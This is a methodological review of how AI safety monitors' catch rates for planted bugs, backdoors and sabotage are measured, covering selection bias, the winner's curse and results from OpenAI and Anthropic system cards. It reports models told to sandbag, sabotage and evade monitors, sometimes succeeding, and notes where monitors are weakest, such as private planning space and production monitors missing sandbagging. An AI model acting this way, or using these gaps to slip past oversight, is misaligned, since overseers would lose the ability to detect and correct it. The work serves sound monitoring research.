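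Jin and Chen compared three prompts. The simplest asked only for a yes or no, another also asked for an explanation, and the longest asked for an explanation and a corrected program whenever the answer was no. The table shows the results for HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks. They call the rejection of correct code a false negative, but here it is labeled a false positive.

| Model | Catch rate, yes or no only | False positive rate, yes or no only | Catch rate, with explanation and fix | False positive rate, with explanation and fix |
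|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.6% | 26.2% | 100% | 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.6% | 26.2% | 99.4% | 36.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 91.5% | 25.6% | 94.5% | 34.1% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 93.3% | 35.9% | 95.1% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.9% | 57.3% | 93.9% | 84.1% |

The longest prompt raised every model's catch rate and false positive rate, much as a lower threshold would. GPT-4o's catch rate rose from 97.6% to 100%, which would look like an improvement in a report that gave only catch rates, but the model was now rejecting nearly three-quarters of the correct solutions. On MBPP, another set of Python tasks, its false positive rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

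A prompt's wording can also move this hidden threshold the other way. Jin and Chen asked for the verdict before the explanation, whereas *RTLReviewBench* asked GPT-4.1 to trace the circuit's behavior and give its reasons before the verdict. That change cut GPT-4.1's false positive rate from 58.8% to 19.3%, but also lowered its catch rate from 98.2% to 91.2%. With catch rates this close to 100%, we can't tell whether either change affected how well the reviewer tells good code from bad, or only how willing it is to reject code.

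Jin and Chen's exact percentages call for some caution. Written requirements can be ambiguous, so some of the rejections may have been reasonable. The paper also reports false positive rates of 36% in one experiment and 46% in another for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on HumanEval with the longest prompt. A ten-point gap between two models could therefore mean little, but GPT-4o's 47-point rise is much too large to dismiss this way.

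In nearly half of the false rejections, the model's main stated reason was that the program's logic was wrong, often without an example of an input that would fail. In another 14%, it had invented a requirement. Jin and Chen reduced these errors by running the original program and the model's proposed fix on the same tests. They overturned the rejection if both programs passed and behaved alike. This cut the average false positive rate of the five models on HumanEval from 54.8% to 16.3%, with only small changes in the number of missed bugs.

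This remedy would work badly for backdoors. A backdoored program passes its ordinary tests with or without the backdoor. If the monitor flagged the program and proposed exactly the right fix, the procedure could find no difference between the original and fixed versions and overturn a correct flag.

In both studies, models also caught some bugs but explained them incorrectly. When models correctly rejected buggy code, Jin and Chen found that their explanations identified the right category of bug between 38% and 75% of the time, depending on the model and the benchmark. In *RTLReviewBench*, 94% of explanations pointed to the real defect. Llama 3.3 70B was an exception, flagging 74% of the buggy modules but correctly explaining the fault in only 41%. OpenAI's stricter standard for CriticGPT would have excluded catches with incorrect explanations.

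### Proving that a planted bug has an effect

In *BuggyMLE*, Wu, Qiang and colleagues (2026) had a model plant bugs in software that trains machine learning systems, then measured how well other models could repair the damage. Repair is a different task from detection, so the success rates aren't catch rates. They also developed a careful way to find planted bugs that do nothing, which could be used in detection tests too.

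The planted changes as a group first had to crash the program or lower its performance by clearly more than the normal variation between runs. This did not show that every change mattered, so the researchers removed the changes cumulatively until performance recovered. They then ran an ablation test, adding each change separately to the clean program and measuring its effect.

In the first pool of 364 planted changes, 97 (27%) made no material difference to the final test score, even though their groups had passed the first check. Wu and colleagues removed nearly all of these from the easier versions of the benchmark. In the hardest version, 1,042 of 1,068 changes had a confirmed effect.

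If 27% of the planted defects were inert, rather than the 5% in the earlier example, filtering would ruin the test set much faster. At the same flagging rates, one round of filtering would leave a set that was about 63% inert. The true figure would probably be lower, because a reviewer might well flag a strange-looking change that had no effect.

To adapt the method to backdoors, researchers could add only the backdoor to the honest program, run the usual validity check, then remove the backdoor and confirm that the hidden behavior stops. If a backdoor depends on several changes together, each would look inert when tested alone, so researchers would have to test them as a group.

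None of these checks used another model's ability to find the bug, so they did not select against the models being tested. They may even have made the bugs easier, because they would reject a bug with a very small effect. Still, the bugs varied in difficulty in a way that matters for backdoors. Some damaged only the final test results and left the score that the repairing model could see unchanged. All ten models that Wu and colleagues examined in detail repaired these silent bugs less often than visible ones.

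### Planted bugs compared with real ones

Models in *RTLReviewBench* missed fewer planted bugs than real ones (1.8% compared with 5.6%). Both kinds came from the same 42 circuits, and the false positive rate on the correct modules was similar in both tests (21% and 22%). Planted bugs were easier for ten of the 12 models. But the totals are small, and every model judged the same circuits, so a few unusually hard ones could have produced much of the difference. Llama alone accounted for nine of the 28 misses on real bugs and four of the nine on planted ones.

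These bugs were easier to catch, perhaps because of how Zhu and Ranawat planted them. They made each one automatically with a single edit, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign or reversing a comparison, and kept it if a simulation confirmed that it changed the circuit's output. A reviewer can sometimes see such an error in a single symbol, whereas a model's own mistake tends to sit inside code that the model wrote to look right.

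Planted bugs can be less crude than these. In *BuggyMLE*, a model rated how plausible each planted bug would be as an honest mistake, and a human expert broadly agreed with its ratings for 27 of 30 bugs. Claude Sonnet 5 completely removed 16% of the bugs rated most plausible, compared with 27% to 28% of the others. Some of the gap between planted and real bugs may therefore come from how natural the code looks.

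People were less likely to fully explain OpenAI's screened bugs than naturally occurring ones, the opposite of the pattern for the hardware bugs. Selection could account for this reversal, because contractors had revised OpenAI's bugs when a critic caught them, while nobody had tested the hardware bugs on a reviewer.

But the two comparisons differ in almost everything else too. The hardware comparison used circuit descriptions, automatic single-symbol edits, and yes-or-no verdicts from models. The OpenAI comparison used mostly Python, bugs planted by people who were paid to be subtle, and critiques written by people. The real bugs also differed, since a human rater had already caught all of OpenAI's. Yang and colleagues found a gap between bugs people had caught and bugs they had missed that was several times the gap of about four points between real and planted hardware bugs. The choice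 of real bugs could therefore have reversed the result even if the critic played no part.

Although the backdoors in BinaryAudit were unscreened and fairly obvious, they were much harder to find than either the real or the planted hardware bugs, so the type of code can matter more than whether anyone selected the flaws. To isolate the effect of selection, the same people would have to plant all the bugs in the same kind of program. A random half would be left as first drafts, and the other half would be screened against one model. A different model would then review both halves at the same false positive rate.

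## What developers' own reports show about monitors

OpenAI and Anthropic also test monitors on models instructed to misbehave without getting caught. These tests are closer to a backdoor test than the bug-finding benchmarks are, because the monitored model plays the adversary. Most cover sabotage in general, not only backdoors in code.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report which OpenAI released with the model that September, has some of the most detailed results. OpenAI concluded that Astra's reasoning was substantially harder to monitor than that of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

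### What OpenAI's monitors could see

Like other recent models, Astra usually writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers or acts. OpenAI used three kinds of monitor. The reasoning-only monitor received the task and the chain of thought. The action-only monitor received the task, the model's answers and its tool use, but no reasoning. The full-context monitor received both the reasoning and the actions, as OpenAI's monitor does in real use. A monitor that reads only a finished program, as in a basic backdoor test, is closest to the action-only kind.

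OpenAI first tested Astra without pushing it to hide anything. Astra performed a task, and Sol, acting as the monitor, answered a question about what Astra had done, such as whether it had cheated on a coding problem. OpenAI summarized the results with g-mean², which is the catch rate multiplied by the share of innocent cases that the monitor correctly clears.

By this measure, the reasoning-only monitor did worse on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning, although the gap narrowed when the reasoning was longer. The full-context monitor also did worse on Astra, while the action-only monitor did better.

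A monitor setting with a higher g-mean² isn't always more useful. In the earlier made-up example of one monitor at several thresholds, a threshold of 15 gave a catch rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 20%, for a g-mean² of 0.72. A threshold of 30 gave a catch rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 1%, for a g-mean² of 0.59. A developer whose traffic is nearly all honest would still choose 30 to limit false alarms.

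Some of the differences between Astra and Sol also came from flaws in the tests. When OpenAI's staff read the apparent misses in one test, they found that most were disagreements between the monitor and the answer key. In another comparison, Sol's lower catch rate came from only two missed cases. The action-only monitor's better results on Astra were partly real, but on one sabotage task it did better because Astra was worse than Sol at hiding the same violation, not because Astra tried less hard.

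The choice of monitor could also have affected the comparison, because Sol judged its own reasoning in one half and that of Astra, a newer model, in the other. If a model judges its own style of reasoning more accurately, this would exaggerate Astra's disadvantage.

### Catch rates when the model tries to evade

OpenAI then tested the monitors in adversarial conditions, which encouraged the model to evade them. In one set of tests, it told the models to sandbag, or deliberately underperform. Both models sandbagged on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge, but only Astra sandbagged on Monorepo-Bench, a set of software-engineering tasks. In another test, OpenAI told Astra to attack a decoy system that it was not supposed to touch.

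| Test and instructions | Monitor | Catch rate on Astra | Catch rate on GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoy attack, no mention of a monitor | Reasoning-only | 100% | Not reported |
| Decoy attack | Full-context | 100% | Not reported |
| WMDP, told to sandbag and evade detection | Reasoning-only, looking for sandbagging | Below 11% | Nearly 100% |
| WMDP, told to sandbag, all conditions | First layer of OpenAI's production monitor | Close to 0% | Close to 0% |
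| Monorepo-Bench, told to sandbag and evade detection | Reasoning-only, looking for sandbagging | 0% | No sandbagging to catch |
| Monorepo-Bench, told to sandbag but not to evade | First layer of OpenAI's production monitor | Below 50% | No sandbagging to catch |
| Monorepo-Bench, told to sandbag and evade detection | First layer of OpenAI's production monitor | 2.1% | No sandbagging to catch |

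In the system card's WMDP result, the monitor's catch rate was nearly 100% for Sol and below 11% for Astra, with both models prompted to evade oversight. The trade publication Forkast described this as a drop in the catch rate when Astra was prompted to evade, but the higher figure is for Sol, not an earlier result for Astra. The result covers only sandbagging on one set of multiple-choice questions, so it doesn't give the monitor's catch rate for sabotage in general.

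Faulty test items can't explain a catch rate that low. OpenAI counted a question as sandbagged if the model got it right in an ordinary run and wrong when told to sandbag. Some of these wrong answers would have been ordinary mistakes, with no sandbagging for the monitor to catch. OpenAI reports that accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9% under the instruction. A model that is right 84.8% of the time would, by chance, get a question right in one run and wrong in the next on at most about 13% of questions. Ordinary mistakes could therefore account for at most about half of the counted questions, and a monitor that caught all the real sandbagging would still have scored about 50%.

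The production monitor's results on WMDP are arguably more worrying. It read the full record but caught almost none of either model's sandbagging, while the reasoning-only monitor caught Sol's nearly every time. The reasoning-only monitor had less information but was looking specifically for sandbagging. The models' actions also provide little evidence of sandbagging, because a deliberate wrong answer looks much like a mistake. With a backdoor, by contrast, the hidden behavior is somewhere in the code.

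Monitors that could see the model's actions did much better when the actions were plainly harmful. In OAI-repo Sabotage v2, OpenAI gave models a real coding task in a copy of its own systems and a secret sabotage task, such as disabling monitoring. Astra was substantially better than Sol at getting past the reasoning-only monitor, but it almost never got past a full-context monitor designed for that test. OpenAI set this full-context monitor to catch as much as possible, with little concern for false alarms.

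The production monitor has a stricter standard, because it assigns each problem a priority and only the top priority pages the security team. Astra sometimes avoided a top-priority alert, but the monitor could still have flagged those cases at a lower priority for a person to see later.

In the decoy test, the reasoning-only monitor's catch rate fell substantially below 100% when OpenAI told Astra about the monitor without asking Astra to evade it, and fell further when OpenAI explicitly asked it to. A catch rate measured on a model that doesn't know about the monitor may therefore overstate the rate for one that does.

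### An instruction to evade is not selection

None of these adversarial results shows what would happen if OpenAI had kept only the attempts its monitors missed. A model told to evade a monitor has to guess what the monitor will flag, while a researcher who filters attempts already knows which ones it flagged.

An instruction can also give the model a motive it would not otherwise have. OpenAI had to tell Astra to attack the decoy because it seldom did so without prompting. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) notes that the findings about evasion come largely from adversarial tests, and that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. The low catch rates are therefore much stronger evidence of what Astra can do when asked than of what it would choose to do.

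OpenAI did use attacks designed against particular models elsewhere in the system card, when it measured how often models refuse dangerous requests. Other models had written these attacks to get past earlier GPT models, so OpenAI expected GPT-5.5 and Sol to score lower, and it warned that the scores did not represent real traffic. The expected disadvantage resembles the penalty that Phang and colleagues found for models that had filtered their own test sets. Half of the attacks came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, which helped show whether Astra's better score extended beyond the attacks it had trained against.

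### Unflagged sabotage by successive Claude models

Anthropic's system cards for several consecutive models report SHADE-Arena results. The main figure is the evasion rate, the share of attempts in which the model completed the harmful side task without the monitor flagging it.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 succeeded without being flagged in 18% of attempts when the monitor could read its reasoning. The monitor was Claude Sonnet 4, a weaker model, set to the threshold Anthropic had used for its internal coding traffic. With extended reasoning turned off, the rate was 16%, compared with 23% for Sonnet 4.5 and 26% for Opus 4.5. When Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a planning space that the monitor couldn't read, the rate was 46%.

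By May, the equivalent figure for a newer model, Claude Opus 4.8, was far lower. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) gives a rate of just over 1% when the monitor could read the model's reasoning. But Anthropic had since changed the monitor, using the same set-up as for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. An outside summary of that model's results, *SHADE-Arena*, says the monitor was based on Opus 4.6 and reasoned before giving its verdict. A companion page, *Covert Capabilities*, gives the rate for Mythos Preview.

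| Model under test | Monitor | Unflagged sabotage, monitor reads the reasoning | Unflagged sabotage, private planning space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 (first result) | Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (remeasured) | Based on Opus 4.6 | Near zero | Similar to Opus 4.8 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Based on Opus 4.6 | About 4–5% | Somewhat above 12% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Based on Opus 4.6 | Just over 1% | 12% |

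The original results for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8 are not directly comparable because the monitor changed. With the same monitor, Opus 4.8 and the similar Opus 4.7 had slightly higher rates than Opus 4.6. The original results alone, which fell from 18% for Opus 4.6 to 1% for Opus 4.8, could wrongly suggest that Opus 4.8 was much worse at hiding sabotage.

Opus 4.6's own rate fell from 18% to near zero, but the better monitor may not explain all of that fall. The methodological problems that Anthropic had disclosed to METR probably made the first rate too high. In the remeasurement, the monitor was also based on Opus 4.6, so it was no longer a weaker model than the one it monitored.

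The later rates also depend heavily on a few tasks. Anthropic ran each model 75 times on each of 24 tasks, so a rate of 1% means about 18 unflagged successes in 1,800 attempts. The large majority of Opus 4.8's unflagged successes came from a single task. If all 18 had come from one task, the model's unflagged success rate on that task would have been 24%. A model that could identify its best task and attack only there would have a success rate closer to 24% than to 1%.

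At the highest reasoning setting, Opus 4.8 also attempted the side task in only about 33% of runs, compared with about 90% for Opus 4.6. Part of its low rate therefore comes from refusals, which have nothing to do with the monitor.

These results are for earlier Anthropic models. The company has since published another *System Card* (2026), for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which it released in September.

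### Training on attempts that a monitor missed

The Opus 4.8 card also includes an experiment that did select on a monitor's verdicts. Anthropic collected successful sabotage attempts by an earlier version of the model, kept only those that a monitor rated as not suspicious, and trained Opus 4.8 on them. The attempts came from a different set of software tasks, so SHADE-Arena could serve as a held-out test.

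In the next table, the last column is the share of completed side tasks that the monitor flagged, calculated from Anthropic's figures.

| Opus 4.8 | Side task completed | Completed without a flag | Catch rate on completed side tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With extended reasoning, before training | 20% | 1.3% | 94% |
| With extended reasoning, after training | 52% | 2.5% | 95% |
| Without extended reasoning, before training | 15% | 4.0% | 73% |
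| Without extended reasoning, after training | 41% | 4.7% | 89% |

The share of attempts that succeeded without a flag rose slightly in both conditions, but neither rise was statistically significant. The catch rate did not fall, and without extended reasoning it rose by about 16 points. Training mainly made the model more willing to carry out the sabotage, and the monitor caught most of the extra cases. Some of the rise in the catch rate could be a spectrum effect, with the trained model completing more of the side tasks that were easy to catch.

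This result is reassuring, but it covers only one round of selection. Anthropic also tried several variants, including selecting attempts that completed the side task whether or not the monitor flagged them, and training the model on some SHADE-Arena tasks and testing it on others. None of the variants increased unflagged sabotage by more than the original experiment did.

Developers can also train against a monitor by accident. Anthropic reports that technical errors exposed Opus 4.8's reasoning to the training process in about 0.1% of training episodes, compared with less than 0.01% for Opus 4.6. Such exposure can make a monitor less reliable, so Anthropic tested how well Opus 4.8 could control what it wrote in its reasoning. Opus 4.8 was among the least able of Anthropic's recent models to do this. OpenAI was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on Astra's reasoning.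 Astra's control over its reasoning increased during training anyway, and OpenAI was still investigating why.

### What METR accepted and doubted

In its external review of Anthropic's risk report for Opus 4.6, METR agreed that the risk of a catastrophe substantially enabled by the model's misaligned actions was very low but not negligible. However, METR was uncertain about one of the claims behind that conclusion, that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to be able to hide misaligned goals from Anthropic's assessment.

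METR mainly objected that Anthropic had not tried hard enough to get the model to evade monitoring. Anthropic had described the 46% rate with private planning as an approximate upper bound for SHADE-Arena. METR expected that further training could raise it, and recommended fine-tuning experiments to test whether models could disguise misaligned reasoning. The later experiment on Opus 4.8 partly addressed this recommendation. METR also had preliminary results suggesting that Opus 4.5 and other recent models could sometimes evade monitoring competently with their reasoning turned off.

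Another doubt concerned using a model to monitor copies of itself. Anthropic had tested situations in which a misaligned monitor might overlook another copy's misbehavior and seen nothing concerning. METR replied that models could probably recognize such situations as artificial. If so, good behavior in the test would be weak evidence of how the monitor behaves in real use.

METR also recommended setting aside some assessment methods and never using them to adjust Anthropic's models, on the same principle as a held-out monitor.

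Anthropic was monitoring only about 10% of its internal coding sessions when METR wrote its review, and METR urged it to move closer to 100%. If the monitored sessions were a random 10%, a monitor that catches 60% of the backdoors in them would catch only about 6% of all backdoors. OpenAI reports that it now monitors all of Astra's internal work that involves tools.

METR had access under a nondisclosure agreement, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, but this arrangement changed only the wording of one minor point. After Anthropic revised its report in response to the review, METR (2026) published a second version that dropped two significant objections and six minor ones.

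Outside testing of Astra's monitors was more limited. The UK's AI Security Institute found that abilities that could help Astra evade monitoring had greatly increased, but it did not test whether Astra could evade a monitor. OpenAI chose the tasks, monitors and thresholds used to measure the catch rates in its card, as Anthropic did for SHADE-Arena.

### What flags from real use can't show

Anthropic reports in its system card for Claude Opus 5 that internal monitoring of real work caught attempts to get around restrictions or access services illegitimately in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. The monitoring found no sandbagging, malicious actions or attempts to evade oversight.

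These findings could mean that the model never did such things or that the monitor missed them. People can investigate a flag and decide whether it was a false alarm, but a miss produces no flag to investigate. An absence of flags can therefore be weak evidence. If a monitor catches 2.1% of sandbagging, as in OpenAI's results on Monorepo-Bench, 50 sandbagged tasks would produce about one flag on average, with roughly a one-in-three chance of none.

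Anthropic's check for sandbagging in its tests of dangerous capabilities has the same limit. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic had Mythos Preview grade 780 records of the model's work, and a researcher then read the five that scored above a set threshold. None showed clear signs of deliberate sandbagging. The researcher identified false alarms by reading those five, but would have missed any sandbagging in the other 775.

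A fall in flags can therefore mean better behavior or a worse catch rate. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past coding tasks with both Astra and Sol in a simulated version of its internal systems. The monitor flagged serious misbehavior 34 times for Astra and 73 times for Sol. The same counts would have appeared if both models had misbehaved equally often and the monitor's catch rate for Astra was 47% of its catch rate for Sol. The flags alone can't rule this out, but it seems unlikely to be the whole explanation, because they cover conspicuous actions such as deleting data without permission, and OpenAI's monitors generally did well when they could see harmful actions.

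OpenAI's most serious category of flag is for actions that form part of a broader misaligned plan. Every flag in this category so far has been either a false alarm or a detection in a synthetic test. Because there are no confirmed cases from real use, OpenAI can measure a catch rate for this category only on cases it creates, and the result depends on how it creates and selects them.

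## How to report a catch rate when attacks were selected

Developers who can measure a catch rate only on backdoors they commissioned need to tell readers how they chose those backdoors. In the earlier made-up pool, the catch rate for the same monitor at the same threshold ranged from 0% to 60%, depending on which programs the researchers kept and which readings they counted. All of these figures were correct, but a reader who saw only one could not have worked out the others.

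### What to disclose

Readers need to know how many backdoored programs the red team started with and how many it had left after each step. Suppose 300 programs remain and the monitor catches 38% of them. That rate covers most of what the writing model produced if the red team started with 350 programs, but only roughly the hardest 1% if it started with 30,000.

Readers need these counts as well as a description of the filter, because the same rule can remove very different shares of the candidates on different datasets. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which looks for factors that influence a model's decisions without appearing in its stated reasoning, gives the number of candidates at each stage of its filtering. One of its filters used the same rule on two datasets and removed 9% to 26% of the candidates on one and 78% to 87% on the other.

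Counts also leave out revisions, because a program the red team revised six times still counts as one. Researchers should therefore report the number of revisions and the catch rate on the first drafts, which McAleese and colleagues did not give for OpenAI's planted bugs.

The report should also name the monitor used for selection and give its version, prompt, threshold and rule for keeping a program, so that readers can check whether the selection favoured or penalised particular models. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese test of whether models refuse harmful medical requests, includes only questions that models from at least two of five families refused. This filter could inflate those families' scores. The paper names each filtering model and compares 15 models from the five families with three from elsewhere. It attributes the large difference between the groups to the strength of the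 Claude and GPT models, not to the filter. Scores on the unfiltered questions would help to separate the two explanations, because a difference in ability should appear there too.

For the same reason, researchers should report the catch rate before and after selection. *Selecting or Solving?* (2026) shows that selection can hide an effect. It tested models that verify answers to questions about videos and found a bias in how often they picked the option labelled A. Restricting the analysis to responses with a certain answer marker removed 22% to 63% of the responses, and the bias was no longer visible. Option A was correct about equally often in the kept and removed responses, so the filter had hidden a real bias by selecting on the verifier's own behaviour.

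The catch rate after selection has to come from a fresh run of the monitor. The readings used for selection understate it, because some attacks were selected partly because the monitor happened to miss them on that run (the winner's curse). Catch rates from held-out monitors also have to be reported alongside it, and the choice of those monitors can completely change the conclusion.

Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, measured this on 11,990 four-option questions that Ukraine published for testing candidates for appeal-court judgeships. Ovcharov hid the questions and asked models to pick the correct answer from the options alone. Claude Haiku 4.5 chose correctly 38% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Ovcharov then gave Haiku eight tries at each item, with the options in random orders, and dropped the items it got right at least five times, which left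 8,128. This filter works like one that keeps the backdoors a monitor missed, except that a low score is desirable here because it means the options reveal less about the correct answer.

| Model | Company | Same pick as Haiku | Correct on dropped items | Correct on kept items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 (did the filtering) | Anthropic | – | 80.0% | 20.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 42.3% | 73.0% | 32.0% |
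| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | 34.9% | 78.9% | 51.5% |
| DeepSeek R1 | DeepSeek | 47.3% | 66.5% | 25.7% |
| Pixtral Large | Mistral | 52.9% | 60.2% | 23.9% |

Every model in the table did much worse on the kept items, so Haiku's failures partly reflected how hard the answers were to guess. But GPT-5.6 still got more than half of them right. Someone who had tested only Pixtral as a held-out model would have concluded that the filter had worked against every model. Researchers should therefore use several held-out monitors, including at least one stronger than the selecting monitor.

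A held-out monitor should at least come from a different model family, but that doesn't guarantee different mistakes. Pixtral agreed with Haiku more often than Sonnet did, even though Sonnet and Haiku are both Anthropic models. Across 12 held-out models, those that agreed more with Haiku tended to lose more from the filtering. The correlation was 0.89, but only 0.58 without Llama 3.1 8B, which picked the first answer 92% of the time. Researchers testing monitors could report how often each held-out monitor's verdicts match the selecting monitor's on the unselected pool, and they should also save every verdict. Ovcharov's run did not save how often Haiku got each item right, so nobody can reproduce the selection exactly from the published data.

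Llama's result also shows why each catch rate needs its own false positive rate. Llama scored 29.2% on the kept items, the third-best result of the 13 models in the main comparison, but the first answer was correct on 29% of those items, so its habit of picking the first answer explained nearly all of its score. Frequent flagging can explain a monitor's catch rate in the same way. If researchers change a monitor's threshold after selecting the programs, they need to measure the false positive rate again.

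Finally, someone who has not seen the monitor's scores should confirm that the surviving programs contain working backdoors. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, found a similar problem in a published test of whether models comply with harmful requests: many of the requests they examined were not clearly harmful. Ten were supposed to violate OpenAI's policy on political activity. Complying with one would clearly have violated it, seven were borderline, and two were plainly harmless. Readers can learn little about safety from a high success rate on such requests.

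The judge that decides whether each attempt succeeded can also introduce errors. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which attacks succeed 50% of the time against each of two systems, and the judge is 80% accurate on both. The measured rates could be 60% and 46% if the judge overcounts successes against one system and undercounts them against the other. If a grader decides whether a monitor's explanation identifies the real backdoor, researchers should report the grader's errors separately for each monitor.

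### A results table, line by line

In this invented example, a red team asks a model for 1,250 backdoored programs, and 1,020 pass an automatic validity check. Monitor A reads each of these once and flags 700, leaving 320 unflagged. Two programmers who have not seen any scores examine the 320 and find 20 with no working backdoor, which leaves 300. They also check 100 of the flagged programs and find a working backdoor in every one, so the researchers assume the pool contains 1,000 real backdoors. The researchers set each monitor's threshold on a separate collection of honest programs, aiming for a false positive rate of 1%.

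| | Monitor A | Monitor B | Monitor C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role | Selected the programs | Held out, same company as A | Held out, different company and model family |
| False positives among 2,000 honest programs | 20 (1.0%) | 24 (1.2%) | 18 (0.9%) |
| Catch rate before selection, 1,000 programs | 70% | 74% | 66% |
| Catch rate on the readings used for selection, 300 programs | 0% | Not applicable | Not applicable |
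| Catch rate on a fresh run, 300 programs | 38% | 46% | 54% |
| Fresh run with the 20 inert programs left in | 36% | 43% | 51% |

Readers can tell from the first line which column to distrust. A is at a disadvantage on the selected programs, and B may be too, because it comes from the same company as A.

The false positive rates are close enough that chance could explain their differences, so the gaps in the lines below don't come mainly from one monitor flagging code more readily.

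Before selection, B is the best of the three and C is the worst. These are the rates to expect if the writing model produces backdoors as it did for this test and nobody selects among them.

The 0% for A follows from how the attacks were selected. The researchers could leave this line out, but including it stops anyone from quoting the 0% as a discovery.

On the fresh run, A catches 38% of the programs it had missed, so many of its original misses were bad luck. With 300 programs, the margin of error is about 5.5 points either way. C, the worst monitor on the full pool, is now the best. Selection lowered A's catch rate by 32 points, B's by 28 and C's by only 12. Many of the programs that are hard for A are evidently also hard for B, while C has different weaknesses that this selection did not target. Without the full-pool line, C would look like the best monitor.

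The last line assumes that no monitor flags the inert programs. These programs lower each catch rate by only two or three points here, but selection raised their share from 2% of the programs that passed the automatic check to 6% of those that A missed. Another round of selection would raise it again.

### Correcting for a lucky winner

A fresh run corrects for luck in choosing individual programs, but not for luck in choosing the most successful of several ways of prompting a model for backdoors. Testing the monitor on new programs made with the chosen prompting method would correct for both, but new programs can take a lot of work if people have to check each one.

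It takes less work to pick the winning approach on half of the programs and report its catch rate on the other half. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) used this method to measure bias in its own results. It compared ways of finding where an AI agent went wrong against the best of three simple rules, which it had originally chosen on the same data used for scoring. Choosing the rule on one half of the data and scoring it on the other, over 2,000 random splits, showed an average bias of 0.011 on a scale from 0 to 1. The bias was largest on the smallest datasets. Choosing among only three rules left little room for luck, and a red team choosing among 50 approaches would have much more. The paper also repeated its comparison with a rule fixed in advance, which needs no correction.

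Splitting leaves only half of the data for each step. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a correction that uses all the data. The paper studies the winner's curse in the scores of top-ranked models on public leaderboards.

In their method, the m-out-of-N bootstrap, they randomly draw m tasks from a benchmark of N, where m is smaller than N and the same task can be drawn more than once. For N = 500, they use m = 268. They rank the models on this sample and record how far the winner's score on it exceeds the same model's score on the full benchmark. They repeat this thousands of times and average the excess. Because small samples are noisier than the full benchmark, they multiply the average by √(m/N), here about 0.73, and subtract the result from the leader's published score.

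The samples have to be smaller than the original because models can be nearly tied. If two models are equally good, one will usually lead slightly on the full benchmark by luck. In a full-sized sample, that lead is about as large as the new noise, so the leading model wins too often and the method gives a wrong estimate of how much the result depends on luck. In a smaller sample, the noise is larger relative to the lead, so either model can win.

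To test the correction, Xu and colleagues split each of 14 benchmarks in half 200 times, ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. With the correction, the top-ranked model's average error fell from 2.38 percentage points to 0.73. In simulations where they knew each model's true score, it fell from 1.41 points to 0.21. The method removed most of the bias, but noise still left individual corrected scores typically off by about 1.5 points.

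On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the correction lowered the two tied leaders' scores from 79.2% to 78.3%. The benchmark's record rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than this 0.9-point drop.

The same calculation could apply to a red team's results if every approach produces a backdoor for the same set of programming tasks. The winner would be the approach with the lowest catch rate, so the correction would raise the reported rate. It can't correct the catch rate if researchers have already removed the programs a monitor caught, because it assumes the tasks are a random sample. Xu and colleagues also warn that it doesn't account for people adapting their entries to the benchmark, and that it can overcorrect when the real differences are about as large as the noise.

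In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) address the problem of developers trying many prompts on a benchmark and reporting the best score. They freeze the shortlist of prompts and split a separate set of questions into halves ten times. In each split, they use the scores on one half to weight the prompts and the scores on the other half to estimate performance. On mathematics questions, with prompts found by random search, the usual best score was on average 3.1 points above their target. Picking the best prompt on one half and scoring it on the other reduced the excess to 1.5 points, and their method was almost exactly on target.

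Part of that advantage comes from the choice of target, which assumes that the developer will use the prompts at random in proportion to their weights. The weights were so nearly equal that a prompt that scored 40% got only about 1.1 times the weight of one that scored 30%. A developer who would use only the best prompt needs a different and usually higher number. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gaps reflect different reporting rules, not errors. A red team also has to choose between reporting the catch rate for its best approach and the average over all its approaches, because the two describe different adversaries.

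### When splitting the data fails

These uses of splitting work because both halves contain observed results. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) shows that splitting can fail when a predictive model supplies results that nobody observed. One of its cases is assigning newly arrived refugees to cities. Officials know whether refugees found work where they went, but not whether they would have found it elsewhere. Researchers train a model to predict this, choose the assignments with the best predictions, and then often use predictions again to estimate how much the new assignments would help.

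Training a second model on separate data for the last step solves the problem if the two models' errors are random, but not if both models make the same errors. In the simplest example that Bastani and colleagues give, the benefit of a treatment rises steadily until just below the maximum dose and then drops to zero. A straight line fits almost all of the data well, but it predicts the greatest benefit at the maximum dose. Fitting a line to any other half of the data gives the same line, so the second model makes the same wrong prediction.

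Such errors persist when the model's form is too simple for the data. They can also persist in a sufficiently flexible model, because regularisation stabilises estimates by shrinking them where data are scarce. Bastani and colleagues simulated a refugee programme with 43 locations in which no assignment could raise overall employment. Evaluating the assignments with the model that chose them still produced estimated gains of around 60%. Evaluating them with models trained on resampled data did not reduce the bias for one of three model types, reduced it for another, and removed most of it for the third.

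Researchers avoid this problem when they run the monitor and count its flags. A catch rate should count programs the monitor misses repeatedly, so those misses aren't an example of the problem. The problem returns if researchers save money by predicting which programs the monitor would miss instead of running it. Many of the programs with the lowest predicted catch rates will have predictions that are too low, and a second predictor trained on other programs may repeat the error.

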